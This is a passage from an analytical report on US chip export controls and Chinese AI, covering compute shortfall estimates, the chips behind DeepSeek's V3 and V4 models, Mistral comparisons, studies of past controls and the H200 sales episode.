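### What the lag shows about chip controls

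Without chip controls, the gap between Chinese and American models might have narrowed faster or closed altogether, so the short lag does not by itself show that the controls have failed. Critics of the controls often infer that they have. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of tightening did not open a lasting gap, and that the gap even narrowed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that DeepSeek and others have engineered their way around the chip shortage, but accepts that the controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies.

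Supporters infer instead that China is still behind because the controls have worked. Heim writes that they have "substantially slowed" Chinese progress. But other handicaps could produce the same lag. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, so they could not afford as many chips even if Washington let them buy freely. American companies also pay young researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Epoch's comparison of Chinese and American models begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it can't show whether the lag grew when the controls took effect.

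By the end of 2025, the controls had probably left China with between a few hundred thousand and 3 million fewer H100-equivalents than it would otherwise have had, after counting smuggled and rented chips. Adding 3 million to Zakaria's figure of 2.8 million would about double China's computing power, which would shorten its lag by six months if methods stand still and by three and a half if they improve threefold a year. Adding only 300,000 would shorten it by between two weeks and a month. By this rough calculation, if China had had free access to chips, its models might now trail American ones by anywhere from one month to more than six. The calculation leaves out any efficient methods that Chinese engineers found because they were short of chips, which would make the effect of the controls smaller.

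## Case histories of developers with and without free access to chips

DeepSeek published the hardware and computing time used for its V3 model of December 2024, so its history shows how a developer copes with too few chips more clearly than national totals do. It has said far less about the chips used for its V4 models of April 2026. Developers that could buy chips freely, such as Mistral in France, offer a comparison.

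### V3 and the six-million-dollar figure

DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of a hedge fund that had a store of powerful Nvidia chips, according to Daily Sabah's *Industry awaits DeepSeek's new model seen as test of China's AI*. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had adapted for China.

| Stage of training | H800 hours |
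|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 |
| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 |
| Post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and reason | 5,000 |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** |

V3's full training run would take 57 days on that cluster and cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to make R1. Business Today's *Can DeepSeek's Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia's $5 trillion dominance?* gives R1's training cost as $6 million over two months, but those figures match V3's run.

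The $5.576 million covers one successful run and is based on renting the chips. It excludes earlier experiments, failed runs, data and salaries. Buying 2,048 of the chips at an illustrative $30,000 each would cost about $61 million.

The number of hours is believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ in all. To finish in the reported hours, the chips must have averaged about 35 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, which is normal. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts 2.5 million hours from a similar formula. DeepSeek published the weights, so anyone can check the model's size, but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it used.

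*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta that took 30.84 million H100 hours to train and performed no better. The paper concludes that export controls can't completely stop a country from building models near the frontier. Most of the elevenfold difference in training hours arises because Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, about eleven times as many as V3 uses. American developers can also build models that use only some of their parameters for each token. OpenAI did so with its open-weight model gpt-oss, which took 2.1 million H100 hours to train, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

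DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not think efficiency had made up for restricted access to chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

### Which chips trained V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models. The larger, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3's. If computing power for frontier training grew 4.2-fold a year, it grew nearly sevenfold in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro, and DeepSeek's largest run fell further behind the frontier in size. Either a shortage of chips or a decision to spend less could explain this.

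DeepSeek also worked hard to make its models more efficient to run. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computing power per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and a tenth of the memory for storing earlier text. Such savings are especially useful to a company that can't buy enough chips to serve its customers.

DeepSeek did not say which chips trained V4. Its technical report mentions that engineers had checked, on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, one method of dividing work between chips, according to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), a page on the city government's website. That method could be used to run the model as well as to train it. Huawei said within hours of the release that its chips had done part of V4-Flash's training, according to a Reuters report carried by The Daily Star, *DeepSeek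 previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Quartz (2026) notes that outsiders do not know how V4's training was split between Huawei and Nvidia chips.

The best evidence so far comes from the published weights. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed them in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which Unemployment Labs published on 12 November 2026. Before training, software fills a model with random-looking numbers generated from a single number called a seed. A GPU divides this job among its processing units, so the number of units affects where each value lands. Training leaves some values untouched, such as those for symbols that never appear in the data. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced these values.

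DeepSeek's V3 matched Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800, H100 and H200. Both V4 models matched the restricted Blackwell generation. DePue then tested the result on real chips. Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that a Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights, and an H100 reproduced the surviving values of V3. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

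This is strong evidence that DeepSeek created V4-Flash's starting values on a Blackwell chip, but weaker evidence about everything after that. A developer can create a model on one system and train it on another, so Huawei's claim to have done part of the training may also be true. V4-Pro's starting values could have come from a specially configured AMD chip, though this is unlikely. The weights also can't show where the chips were, and DeepSeek could have lawfully rented them abroad, since the remote-access rule came months later. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* adds that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by mid-November.

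DePue estimates from V4-Pro's size and training data that training it needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with a range of 750 to 6,000 chips. The central estimate is well under 1 per cent of the computing power in Zakaria's national count, which fits Heim's point that a country short of chips can still supply enough for a few large training runs.

### Training on Huawei chips

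In June 2026 a Huawei-led team claimed to have post-trained V4-Pro on about 1,000 of Huawei's 910C chips (*SLAI T-Rex*, 2026). The Shenzhen government publicised the result, according to James's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026). Huawei and Shenzhen, its home city, both benefit from the claim.

Even if the claim is accurate, it concerns post-training, which is usually a much smaller job than pre-training. Post-training took only 0.2 per cent of V3's chip hours. The share has grown since, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a MiniMax model whose post-training by trial and error took about 258,000 H800 hours, but that is still less than a tenth of V3's pre-training. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips do well at running models but struggle to train them.

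DeepSeek reportedly tried to train on Huawei chips before V4 but went back to Nvidia because of chip quality problems, slow connections and immature software. This account comes from 4o4 AI, a small website, and is thin evidence, but it fits the software problems that Epoch AI has described. Radar Digital's *DeepSeek V5 could be trained with Huawei Ascend 950 in 2027* (2026) says DeepSeek plans to move pre-training to Huawei chips for its next model. DeepSeek has not confirmed this.

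Models from two other Chinese developers are better evidence than V4 that a Chinese developer can do without Nvidia. Z.ai announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei chips, Daily Sabah reports, although an image generator may need far less computing than a frontier language model. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the weights Meituan has released.

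### Three other answers to the shortage

Moonshot followed almost the same path as DeepSeek. It disclosed training Kimi K2 and K2.5 on H800s, and DePue's method matches Kimi K3, released in July 2026, to Blackwell. Six weeks before K3, Moonshot released a coding model made mostly of older Hopper-era weights, with a small part that matches Blackwell, so the company was probably switching to Blackwell in the first half of 2026. DePue estimates that training K3 took 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips.

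The newest Z.ai and Alibaba language models that DePue could examine match Nvidia's Hopper chips. These could be old H800s, H200s that Beijing let in, or rented or smuggled H100s. Alibaba also designs its own chips, and in April 2026 it announced a data centre in southern China with 10,000 of them for training and running models, Daily Sabah reports.

The controls did not push all Chinese developers towards domestic hardware. At least some obtained newer American chips, others apparently kept using older ones, and the largest companies could afford to develop an alternative at the same time.

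### Who gains from which account

Nvidia profits if Washington allows more sales. According to Business Today, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek optimised its models for Huawei's chips. The prediction may be right, but it is also an argument for letting Nvidia sell to China. Nvidia also called reports that DeepSeek had smuggled Blackwell chips for V4 "far-fetched", though proof of large-scale smuggling would strengthen the case for tracking Nvidia's chips.

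American laboratories gain from the opposite account, because if their Chinese rivals depend on restricted American chips, tighter controls would hold those rivals back. DePue used to work for one such laboratory, and the senior researchers who checked his findings are unnamed employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Soha. But he published his method and the models' weights are public, so readers can check his findings themselves, which they cannot do with an unnamed official's claim about the same chips.

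Chinese developers have reasons both to publicize a chip shortage and to play it down. A shortage makes their successes look more impressive and excuses their failures, but complaining about it suggests to Washington that the controls work. A company that admitted to using Blackwells might expose its suppliers to prosecution. DeepSeek therefore had good reason to disclose its H800s and to stay quiet about V4's hardware, whatever chips it used.

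Liang's complaint is more convincing than most because his company and others apparently went on to use newer chips. DePue finds traces of Blackwell chips in models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. He estimates that the chips for five of their training runs would cost more than half a billion dollars to buy. Companies would hardly spend that much, or rent such chips abroad, if newer hardware made no difference to them.

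### Mistral

Mistral AI could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout this period. It trained Large 3, an open-weight model about the size of DeepSeek's V3, on 3,000 H200s. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the ten best open-weight models all came from China, so Large 3 was not among them. Mistral released a preview of its next model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026. According to Gerke's *Large 4*, Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips.

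The scores below come from version 4.3.2 of Artificial Analysis's general index, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The last column gives Mistral's own statement about Large 4. For the Chinese developers, it gives the chip generation that DePue matched to their recent models, which were not always the models in the table.

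| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task | Developer's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 46 | $0.13 | Hopper |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 45 | $2.01 | Hopper |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 44 | $2.00 | Blackwell |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 42 | $0.25 | Hopper |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 39 | $0.27 | Blackwell |
| Large 4 Preview | Mistral | 38 | $1.13 | Blackwell |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | DeepSeek | 36 | $0.67 | Blackwell |

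Xiaomi's model is the closest in size to Mistral's Large 4, and it scored 8 points higher at about a ninth of the cost per task. If Xiaomi trained it on Hopper chips, those chips were an older generation than Mistral's.

Large 4 did better in some specialised fields. It scored 82 per cent on one cyber test, ahead of the 79 per cent for Xiaomi's model, but did worse than that model on the other two. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that Large 4 beat Kimi K3 on legal work and GLM-5.3 on finance, but trailed Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a software test.

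If Chinese developers trained more heavily than Mistral on published test questions, their lead over it should shrink on version 5 of the index, released in late October. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that private questions or hidden answers make up 60 per cent of that version's weight. GLM-5.3 scores 32 on it, while Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* lists Large 4 at 26. The gap only fell from 7 points on the older version to 6, so published questions probably explain little of it.

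Pierre Stock, a Mistral vice-president, said that the company used two to three times fewer chips than its Chinese competitors, according to Punto Informatico's *Mistral Large 4*. That would mean the competitors used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 chips. The claim looks doubtful. DePue's central estimates for the Chinese models range from 500 to 3,000 chips, and only the top of his range for Kimi K3 reaches 8,000. Mistral also has an interest in appearing efficient. Chip hours would be a fairer comparison, because chip counts depend on how long a run lasts.

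### State-backed projects

Public projects outside the United States and China have mostly trained smaller models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists Apertus, a Swiss model that took about 6 million H200 hours on 4,096 chips. Apertus has about a tenth as many parameters as DeepSeek's V3 but took more than twice as many chip hours to train, partly because it uses all its parameters for every token. Singapore's SEA-LION project instead continued training American open-weight models. Its 70-billion-parameter version took about 76,000 chip hours, under 3 per cent of V3's total.

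The Gulf states and South Korea have secured far more chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, about nine times as many chips as Mistral's cluster has. A month earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would supply South Korea's government and companies with more than 260,000 GPUs.

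So far these chips have not produced a leading model. Artificial Analysis called Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China, so no Emirati, Saudi or South Korean model it had tested by October 2026 scored above 38. One Emirati model, K2 Think, was adapted from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which shows that developers in a country with good access to American chips may still build on Chinese work. Humain has also looked abroad, and Mistral AI announced a collaboration with it in August 2026. But it is early to judge, because permission to buy chips does not mean they have been delivered, data centres take time to build, and their owners may rent much of the capacity to foreign companies.

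### Permission to buy and chips in hand

Mistral has freer access to chips than Xiaomi and Z.ai but has not outperformed them, which suggests that talent, money and customers matter a great deal too. China also has many more serious developers than Europe, and the best of a large group will tend to beat a lone entrant.

The comparison between Mistral and Alibaba doesn't show that chips make little difference to China. Mistral was allowed to buy chips, but that doesn't mean it had many. Its 3,800 chips would cost roughly $270 million at DePue's price of about $70,000 per Blackwell. Alibaba may well have had more computing power than Mistral, even though it faces American restrictions and Mistral does not. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what either company would have achieved with more chips.

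Comparing each developer's models with its own earlier ones avoids some of these problems. Gerke reports that, by Mistral's figures, the company's success rate on a test of automated office work rose from 6.3 per cent with its previous model to 59.9 per cent with Large 4. Moonshot moved to Blackwell chips just before its scores rose sharply with Kimi K3. Both improvements are consistent with better chips helping, but training methods improved over the same months, and neither company has published enough to separate the two effects.

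Mistral's next model may be a better test. Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk, says "significantly outperforms" any open-weight models* (2026) reports that the company raised about $3.4 billion in September, enough to buy about 48,000 Blackwells if it spent everything on them. If Mistral builds a much larger cluster and still trails Chinese developers that have fewer chips, the main cause must be something other than access to chips.

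## What changed in China after each tightening and loosening

Comparing companies as different as Mistral and Alibaba reveals little about the effects of American policy. Following the same companies, or the same country, through a rule change avoids some of this problem. The US has changed its chip rules often enough to allow many such comparisons, but few are good. The most convincing study concerns a rule from 2007.

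### What a before-and-after study needs

Suppose a group of Chinese companies files 100 patents in the year before a control and 150 in the year after. The control may not have caused the whole increase, because companies that it did not touch may have filed more patents too. If a similar untouched group went from 100 to 130, the estimated effect of the control is 20 patents:

effect = (150 − 100) − (130 − 100) = 20

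Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It is reliable only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the export control. The export control must also have a clear date, and no other change around that date can have affected one group more than the other.

Chip controls rarely meet these conditions. The October 2022 rule hit every Chinese AI developer at once, so there was no unaffected Chinese group to compare them with. Companies stockpiled chips ahead of some later rules, which makes it unclear when those rules began to have an effect. OpenAI also released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rule, and developers everywhere changed their plans. A study that uses yearly or even quarterly figures can hardly separate the effects of the rule from those of ChatGPT.

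### Software copying around four American decisions

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) uses weekly data to get around this. It counts forks, the copies that programmers make of public software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The four dates it studies are the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. It compares China with the United States, and language-model projects with other software.

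Around these dates, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the Chinese series and 0.012 in the American one. The difference is about one extra copy of each project every eight weeks, and it was largest around the chip controls. Jin and colleagues think Chinese programmers turned to software they could run and alter themselves when access to American technology became less certain, though they claim only an association.

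Even the association is doubtful. Jin and colleagues infer a programmer's country from the time of day, counting every copy made up to hour 17 as Chinese and every later one as American. If the hours are in universal time, as they normally are in GitHub's public records, the Chinese series covers three-quarters of the day. That includes working hours in Europe and the morning in New York, so a burst of interest in Germany or India would count as Chinese.

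Another problem is that the study measures each change from the week before the decision. The week before 7 October 2022 was China's National Day holiday, so Chinese activity would have risen afterward anyway. Comparing language-model projects with other software removes some of this error, but the 0.143 and 0.012 estimates do not include that correction. DeepSeek's release of V3 within a month of the December 2024 rule gave programmers another reason to copy Chinese AI software.

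Jin and colleagues also report that Chinese researchers shifted towards methods that save computing power after the 2022 controls. Their chart subtracts the number of American contributions to papers on these methods from the number of Chinese ones, so it would rise if China's total output grew faster, even if neither country's priorities changed. For example, if efficiency papers always made up a tenth of each country's AI research, and output grew from 1,000 papers each to 2,000 in China and 1,500 in the United States, China's lead in efficiency papers would rise from zero to 50. The share of each country's AI papers that deal with efficiency would be a better measure.

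If controls did push Chinese developers towards open-weight models, that would matter for safety, because nobody can recall such a model after its release. But China's government was already promoting open-source software in its 2021 five-year plan, before the first chip controls.

### Companies under older restrictions

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, uses a much better comparison group. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of civilian products that also had military uses. Officials first chose 77 product categories, then dropped 18. The study compares Chinese companies that imported the restricted products with companies that imported products in the dropped categories.

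Companies that lost access cut their imports sharply and did more research of their own. Their spending on research and development rose by 49.1 per cent relative to the comparison group, their patenting by 41.3 per cent and their number of active inventors by 30.4 per cent. The two groups of products differed, since officials dropped some partly because of America's share of exports. But Liu and colleagues checked the result by matching similar companies.

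This is good evidence that an export control can cause Chinese companies to innovate more, but it doesn't show that they replaced what they had lost. AI chips are also harder to replace than most goods on the 2007 list, because making them takes memory and machines that the United States restricts as well.

Studies of the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence, contradict each other. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) followed companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that being put on the Entity List raised their R&D and patent applications. *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found that American sanctions lowered the number and quality of the targeted companies' patents, mainly because the companies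 worked less with American inventors.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of companies. Cao and colleagues found that sanctions did less harm to companies that already had many patents, and listed companies tend to be large. The choice of patents also matters. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) notes that researchers can check for citations of American science in patent families covering only 1 per cent of Chinese patents.

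Neither study fully isolates the effect of the Entity List. Washington probably lists companies that are advancing quickly, and those would have filed more patents anyway. The trade war also began in the same years. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) estimates that after American tariffs took effect, American patent applications in China fell by 40 per cent relative to those from other countries in the affected fields, while Chinese applications in the United States fell by 30 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' data also end just as the chip controls begin.

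*Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, is sometimes cited in this debate, although it covers chip companies in the United States and allied countries rather than in China. It examines R&D spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 of these companies since 2017 and finds no substantial evidence that the controls harmed their innovation. The AI boom raised chip companies' revenue over the same period, which could have hidden a loss. CEPA, another think tank, cites New York Federal Reserve research estimating that export controls cost American companies $130 billion in market value. Both findings could be right, because a company can lose market value and still protect its research budget.

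### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, forecasts that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia even if it produces about twice as many chips as the highest public estimate.

| Year | Huawei's AI chips, high case | Nvidia's AI chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
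| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

CFR forecasts that Huawei's chip count will grow faster than Nvidia's, but that Nvidia's chips will improve much more. It expects the best American chip to go from five times as powerful as Huawei's best to 17 times by late 2027. Two chips that Huawei planned for 2026 have lower ratings than the 910C, which it already sold.

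The forecast has held up fairly well. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026. At that rate it would ship about 1.1 million for the year, slightly above CFR's main estimate of a million and far below its high case. Epoch AI's estimate is similar, putting Huawei's computing power in 2026 at under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Even that may overstate Huawei's computing power. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100, below the 77 per cent implied by its rating, so the 572,000 chips may have done the work of only about 340,000 H100s.

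The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's chip output more than the supply of processor dies does. CFR cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could get 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only enough memory to finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips. Each 910C uses two dies, so Huawei would have memory for between a quarter and two-fifths of the dies. Many of the dies also came from TSMC, through Huawei's front company, so Huawei's sales are a poor guide to how well China can make chips.

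Chipmaking tools are the other limit. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, writes in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) that without that pressure SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have received its first machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. He thinks SMIC could have become second only to TSMC in advanced chips. Instead, its technology remains at roughly the level Nvidia last used for the A100, released in 2020.

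The best argument that controls have helped Chinese chipmakers is that they made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips and tools. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Beijing had urged companies to do this for years, but they resisted because foreign products were better. They changed their minds when they feared losing foreign supplies. Chinese toolmakers held only 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls, despite state support since 2014. Their share rose to 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025, though most of the gains were probably in tools for older kinds of chip.

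However, Chinese toolmakers' market share can rise even if they sell no more machines. If China buys 90 foreign machines and 10 Chinese ones, and a ban cuts the foreign purchases to 10, the Chinese share rises from 10 to 50 per cent. Self-sufficiency in AI chips can rise the same way. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* puts it at 41 per cent in 2025, up from less than 10 per cent in 2020. Output would be better evidence. CSIS links a 9.8 per cent fall in China's chip output in 2022 to the controls, but these began in October, too late to explain most of the full-year fall.

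China's drive for self-reliance began before 2022. ITIF (2025), a think tank that opposes much of the current policy, lists national chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The size of the funds grew by 8 per cent a year from 2014 to 2019 and by 11 per cent a year from 2019 to 2024. The controls may explain the faster growth, but three funds are too few to tell. Beijing had also set a target for China to make 70 per cent of the chips it used by 2025, but the country reached only about 30 per cent.

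CSIS has also published the opposing argument, in a paper that rejects the assumption that Beijing's strategy depends mainly on what Washington does (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The paper argues that if America sold China its best nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them as fast as possible and pass the technology to its own shipyards.

Much of this dispute comes from treating bans on chips and bans on chipmaking tools as one policy. A ban on Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, while a ban on EUV machines and memory stops Huawei from making enough chips for them. The chip ban has probably sped up Chinese chip development somewhat, but the ban on machines and memory has slowed production, and so far that effect looks larger.

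### The H200 and a buyer that refuses

In December 2025, the United States approved H200 sales to China, the largest loosening since the controls began. Beijing kept most of the chips out, so the approval did not show what Chinese developers would do with more American chips.

In August 2025, after Washington allowed sales of the weaker H20 again, Beijing told companies to stop buying it. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that this stranded about 700,000 chips. Nvidia still planned to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In January, Beijing ordered customs agents to block the H200s. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on 22 April that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China.

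By then American officials were approving buyers, and Financial Express counts ten, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that in July Chinese officials told some companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running models. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 were still in Hong Kong.

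Nvidia's accounts roughly fit these reports. At $40,000 a chip, its $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China in the quarter ending 25 October would equal 60,000 H200s, or 10,000 each for six companies. But the total covers every licensed Hopper product, and Nvidia doesn't say how much came from the H200.

Chinese developers can't legally get more chips than Washington allows, Beijing allows, Nvidia can supply or buyers want, whichever is lowest. By May 2026 Washington had approved about 879,000 chips, but Beijing's reported limit for the H200 was under 200,000. As long as Beijing's limit is the lowest, Washington can loosen its rules, or tighten them somewhat, without changing how many chips arrive. US approval still lets Beijing choose when to admit the chips, which it couldn't do under a ban.

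The Chinese government's refusal has raised costs for Chinese companies. CNA reports that by late October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier. Buyers probably wouldn't pay that much if Huawei could supply an equal product. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow. The order is worth over $35 billion at list prices, nearly 15 times the quarter's Hopper sales, but as with the H200, it may not lead to a delivery.

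CFR argued in December 2025 that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Washington then offered the better H200, but Beijing refused most of those too. It may have been holding out for Blackwell. Beijing also seems to have wanted to keep customers for Huawei. It preferred Chinese processors for everyday use, and Reuters reported a proposal to make companies buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200.

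Even the few H200s that got through could help the companies that received them. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H200s would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in ninety days, three times what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. Most of the chips arrived after August, so models that benefited from them would probably appear in 2027.

The effect of Nvidia's decision in November to stop shipping AI chips to China will also be hard to isolate. The company gave no reason. Washington had just tightened its rules, and Jensen Huang, whom The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* calls the loudest advocate of sales to China, had lost his post as chief executive the week before. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thinks Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators. Beijing's limits had also left the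 company with little to sell in China. If Chinese developers slow down in 2027, researchers will struggle to tell which of these changes was responsible.

### Slower now, stronger later

Export controls may reduce China's computing power now but leave it with a stronger chip industry in ten years. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* therefore argues that the value of the controls depends on whether transformative AI arrives within two or three years or takes a decade or more.

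A rough calculation shows what each side must believe. Let R be the computing power China would have had without controls, divided by what it has. Let k be the yearly growth of its computing power with controls, divided by the growth it would have had without them. If growth is threefold instead of 2.5-fold, for example, k is 1.2. China has made up its loss after

t = log R / log k years.

Estimates in an earlier section of China's shortfall at the end of 2025 range from a few hundred thousand to 3 million H100-equivalents, compared with an estimated total of 2.8 million. The table uses 300,000 for the low end of that range.

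| Increase in yearly growth caused by controls | Time to recover from a large shortfall | Time to recover from a small shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (k = 1.05) | 15 years | 2 years |
| 20% (k = 1.2) | 4 years | 7 months |
| 50% (k = 1.5) | 22 months | 3 months |

With a large shortfall in China's computing power and a 20 per cent boost to its growth, controls would help the United States if decisive AI arrived by 2029 and hurt the country if it arrived later. Nobody has measured the boost. Chinese chips make up only about a third of China's computing power, so to produce a 20 per cent boost alone, their own growth would have to be about 60 per cent higher at first. If controls on chipmaking tools hold back Chinese production by more than the extra demand raises it, k is below 1 and China never makes up its loss.

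Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues for loosening the controls. It accepts that a strict blockade might have made sense if a few years' delay would let American companies reach superintelligence first. But it says AI progress has plateaued, so the controls mainly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese ones. It adds that the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) built its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips.

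Brookings described a plateau in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. If there was one, it did not last. In CAISI's tests that May, the newer GPT-5.5 did far better than Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber attack exercises. The claim about GLM-5 also looks weaker now that DePue has matched the newest Z.ai language models he could examine to Nvidia's Hopper chips. Neither point shows that superintelligence is near, but a policy that depends on slow progress needs better evidence that progress is slow.

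A second justification for loosening doesn't depend on timing. Another Brookings article argues that the United States should limit China's economic incentive to improve its own chips, and selling it American chips might do that. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* counters that Beijing wants to buy American chips and build up its own industry at the same time. The H200 episode supports this view, since Beijing turned away chips its companies badly wanted rather than let them depend on Nvidia. Supporters of controls also have less to fear from sales, at least while Beijing keeps refusing the chips.

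In July 2025, Miller took a position between the two camps. He finds that controls on tools greatly slowed Chinese chipmaking and that the shortage of chips kept Chinese companies from building AI data centres abroad. But he concludes that controls had "not seriously slowed" the improvement of Chinese models, because these scored close to American ones. He compares SMIC with what it might have become without controls, but he compares Chinese models only with American models. Chinese models might also have improved faster without controls. He does suspect that controls made it harder for Chinese companies to serve users, and notes that DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1.

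CFR makes the strongest case for keeping controls. It argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, which leaves computing power as America's one real advantage. Exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029, but Beijing's limits kept exports far below that number. The United States may also have another advantage, since by CFR's own figures American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. Some of that difference arose because Chinese companies couldn't buy enough chips, but if much of it was due to a lack of money, unrestricted sales would close less of the gap than CFR fears.

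Tighter controls are already hurting Chinese companies. After the November rule on remote access, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The later benefit, greater self-sufficiency in chips, is still mostly a promise. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70 per cent self-sufficiency by 2028. Beijing had hoped to reach that share by 2025.

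## What safety requirements cost American developers

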